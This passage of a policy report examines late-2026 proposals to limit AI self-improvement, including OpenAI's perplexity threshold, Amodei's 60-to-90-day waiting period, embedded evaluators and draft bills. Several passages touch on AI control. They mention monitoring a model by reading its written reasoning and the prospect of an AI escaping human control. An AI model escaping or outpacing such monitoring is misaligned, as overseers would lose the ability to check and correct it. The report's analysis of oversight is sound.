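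A company that watches only for autonomous research could miss all of this. METR made this objection to Anthropic's February Risk Report and returned to the subject in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Claude had not worked alone on any of the research that Anthropic measured that summer.

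## Proposals for shared thresholds and outside checks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each write their own thresholds and decide when a model has reached them. When METR and Anthropic disagree about whether a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold, Anthropic's judgement therefore prevails. From September to November 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limits for the whole industry. OpenAI wants companies to agree on a common measure of capability, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to legislate.

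In September OpenAI called for international standards, including common measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI) and oversight rules that would trigger a review. It also said, "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today". That fits the outside evidence, but a review that waited for full autonomy would miss the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. In an essay the same month, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued that commitments such as the Preparedness Framework should become requirements that auditors, governments or international bodies enforce, according to AInauten's summary, *An Alien Mind*.

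### How perplexity works

OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in a test passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Suppose it gave the three tokens that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4, the model's typical probability for the right token. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

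Developers usually work with the logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

In the example, this is ln 4, or about 1.39. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures in its *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, they come from a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI kept out of training. The middle columns below show the converted figures, assuming natural logarithms.

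| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| The next level | 0.68–0.70 | About 2 | About 50% | Unknown |

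A plausible reason for the connection is that a model has to grasp something of what a program does, or where a proof is going, to predict its next line. Pachocki therefore treats pretraining as the source of a model's abilities, which later training draws out. But he admits that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know what will appear at 0.70.

Perplexity has two advantages over the companies' present thresholds. It has been informative since GPT-2, whereas benchmarks saturate. A developer can also calculate it as soon as pretraining ends, before staff use the model, while a doubled rate of progress becomes visible only after they have used it.

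The measure also does not depend on who did the research, which Pachocki considers a strength. He worries less about the share of work that AI automates than about AI discovering better pretraining methods. He thinks an "avalanche" of such discoveries is conceivable as soon as 2027, too fast for work on monitoring to keep up. OpenAI's scores improved steeply in 2026, but he attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and in smaller part to automation. An outsider could not have learned that from the scores. Perplexity also would not show that AI had taken over all the research if the pace of progress stayed normal.

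### What a perplexity limit would miss

Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but does not lower its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning. The step from o1 to o3, OpenAI's own example of a generational improvement, came in that period. A developer close to an agreed limit could also stop pretraining early and use its chips for reinforcement learning, making its model more capable without changing the score. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements for this reason, but many of those are the tests that keep saturating.

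Scores from different companies are hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with values of −ln p that add up to 80 for each. If one model splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.64. The second model appears to have passed OpenAI's next level, though it predicts the passage no better than the first. As Mint's *Explained* notes, a comparison needs the same test data and the same way of splitting text. A model that is familiar with similar code could also score better on OpenAI's test without being more capable in general.

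Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. It uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI and, with OpenAI's permission, ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, where it scored 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, said this was close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. For other companies, he suggests using other test sets and measuring the loss per byte of text, which removes the problem of different tokens. But Microsoft tested only its own model. According to InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. If that code were published, developers could train on it. An independent body that held secret test text and ran every company's model on it would avoid both problems.

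No text is perfectly predictable, and nobody knows how low the score can go. A drop from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only about a sixth if the floor is 0.30. Equal drops in the score therefore can't be treated as equal gains in capability. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a more basic doubt from Google DeepMind researchers, who say a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

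On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted perplexity as the most promising basis for shared thresholds, to be used with other evaluations. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it became too intelligent for people to understand, so there should be limits on how far AI exceeds people. To pass the first limit, a company would have to show it could still monitor its models. Pachocki's example of a sufficient advance is a successor to the current monitoring method, in which another system reads a model's written reasoning.

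He set neither a first limit nor a date. The condition for passing that limit may be harder to write, because "able to monitor" could be interpreted as loosely as "superhuman" in OpenAI's Critical threshold. Critics of that threshold had at least proposed a number, a two-month time horizon.

### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published a few hours before Altman and Brockman's post, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a rule for pacing the frontier as a whole. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, frontier companies would have to assess their safeguards whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as releases. Both provisions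 would therefore cover research inside a company before any release.

The speed limit deals directly with self-improvement. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance later frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

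The comparison fits because a fixed wait slows a fast loop more than a slow one. If a generation takes four months to build, a 60-day wait lengthens the cycle by half. If AI cuts the building time to one month, the same wait triples the cycle. Even if building a model took no time, the wait would limit development to about six generations a year. The real slowdown would be smaller, because the previous model could continue doing research during the wait.

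This rule also avoids some of the hardest measurements, such as how much research AI leads and how fast progress would have been without it. But somebody must decide whether a model is "much more capable", and a company could try to avoid the wait by building a series of slightly better models. The exemption for safety work creates a similar difficulty, since a tool that finds bugs in safety experiments may also find them in other experiments.

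Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improvement would take six more generations to reach the decisive level of capability. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, which is little time to solve problems that safety researchers have worked on for years.

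Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders saw neither the original date nor the delay, and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. It accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because the company had reported a delay of more than a month in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

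For pacing in general, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power. Under his proposal, regulators could stop a company from training or deploying a model above a threshold if its safeguards had not improved to match. Like OpenAI, he gives no values for the thresholds. Earlier in November, Leicht (2026) had warned in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice, and that policymakers might adopt a flawed version unless someone worked out a better one first. The November proposals specify the waiting period but leave the thresholds almost as vague as before.

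### Evaluators inside the companies

Any shared limit needs someone who can check that companies observe it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes embedded evaluators, outside specialists such as METR's staff who would have ongoing access to a company, similar to an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine a model's training as well as the finished model. Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

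Anthropic committed to this in September and has begun working with evaluators. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such access would help most with the thresholds that outsiders can't test. An evaluator who can see how staff use a model could check whether the model has the effect of an engineering assistant, or whether a company kept it out of capabilities research for 14 days.

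Access has been more limited than promised. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that companies let evaluators in and then restrict what they see to protect intellectual property. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment for that reason, which leaves the public relying on METR's word. This is considerably better than relying on Anthropic's word alone, provided that the evaluator can publish an unwelcome conclusion without losing access.

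Regular reports would be less intrusive. According to Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, Apollo Research wants the government to receive reports on how much of the AI development loop companies have automated. These reports could start with Anthropic's automation index and OpenAI's agent-workdays, though they measure different things. Companies still disclose so little that Perrigo (2026), in TIME's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, called an outside report published in October a rare look at how they are trying to build self-improving AI.

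### Routine development and self-improvement

Before companies can report or restrict recursive self-improvement (RSI), they need to agree on what it includes. Amodei sets the threshold at full RSI, with no human involvement, but most of the work that matters still involves people. A company could have one person approve each training run and claim to be below the threshold, even if that person understood very little about the run.

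The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has started a programme on this problem. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first article in a series from that programme, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configuration matters because the same model can be harmless in one and risky in another. GPT-5.6 Sol might rewrite a kernel that engineers then test, or it might choose the training data for its successor and judge the result itself. A rule based only on the model's ability would apply equally to both jobs, while one based on configuration could require more checks for the second. But a configuration rule would need records of who set the goal and who accepted the result.

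### Laws and bills

Companies already write some safety documents to satisfy the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers self-improvement, is one example, and Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53. Mowshowitz sees this as evidence that a company can submit one document for the law and base its real decisions on another.

Anthropic's federal proposals treat automated research inconsistently. In June, Amodei asked for mandatory testing for several risks, including automated R&D, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The company's draft bill gives the government much narrower grounds for blocking a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It must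 also threaten, in the near term, to cause more than $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Under these terms, the government could not block a model solely because it doubled the pace of AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, told critics that the draft omits some of what the company wants, partly because ideas such as pacing are too new to have been put into legal language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes the reply but still finds the draft unacceptable, particularly because it would override some state laws. Amodei's November essay asks for a federal minimum that states could exceed in most areas.

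The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, has a broader test. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". That wording is a poor fit for self-improvement because the danger may build up over several generations of models before any catastrophe is imminent.

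### The case against shared limits

Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, list new cures and abundant robotic labour among the benefits that slower AI progress could delay. If automated research turned out to be safe, a strict limit would have delayed them unnecessarily.

Others suspect the companies' motives. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that incumbents would write the rules and shut out newcomers, because only large laboratories could afford to comply. He also asks who would control a regulator that could switch models off. Anthropic's framework partly addresses the first concern by covering only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up would be exempt until it grew, but it would then face rules that its largest rivals had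 helped to write. The exemption is also risky because better training methods could let a smaller company build a dangerous model.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Two full 90-day delays could erase a six-month lead. He therefore wants tighter controls on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The waiting period depends on those controls working, or on China accepting similar limits.

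Companies could reach an agreement among themselves without waiting for Congress, but it may break competition law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) addresses this risk, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination will need government support. A promise by rivals not to train below a certain perplexity would be especially vulnerable to an antitrust challenge, because they would be agreeing not to build a better product.

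Some critics reject pacing because it permits too much. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Fist and Khan instead recommend preparations that would have little downside if the risks proved overblown. By that standard, access for evaluators and reports on automation are easier to justify now than a fixed perplexity limit, because both would be useful even if no slowdown were necessary.
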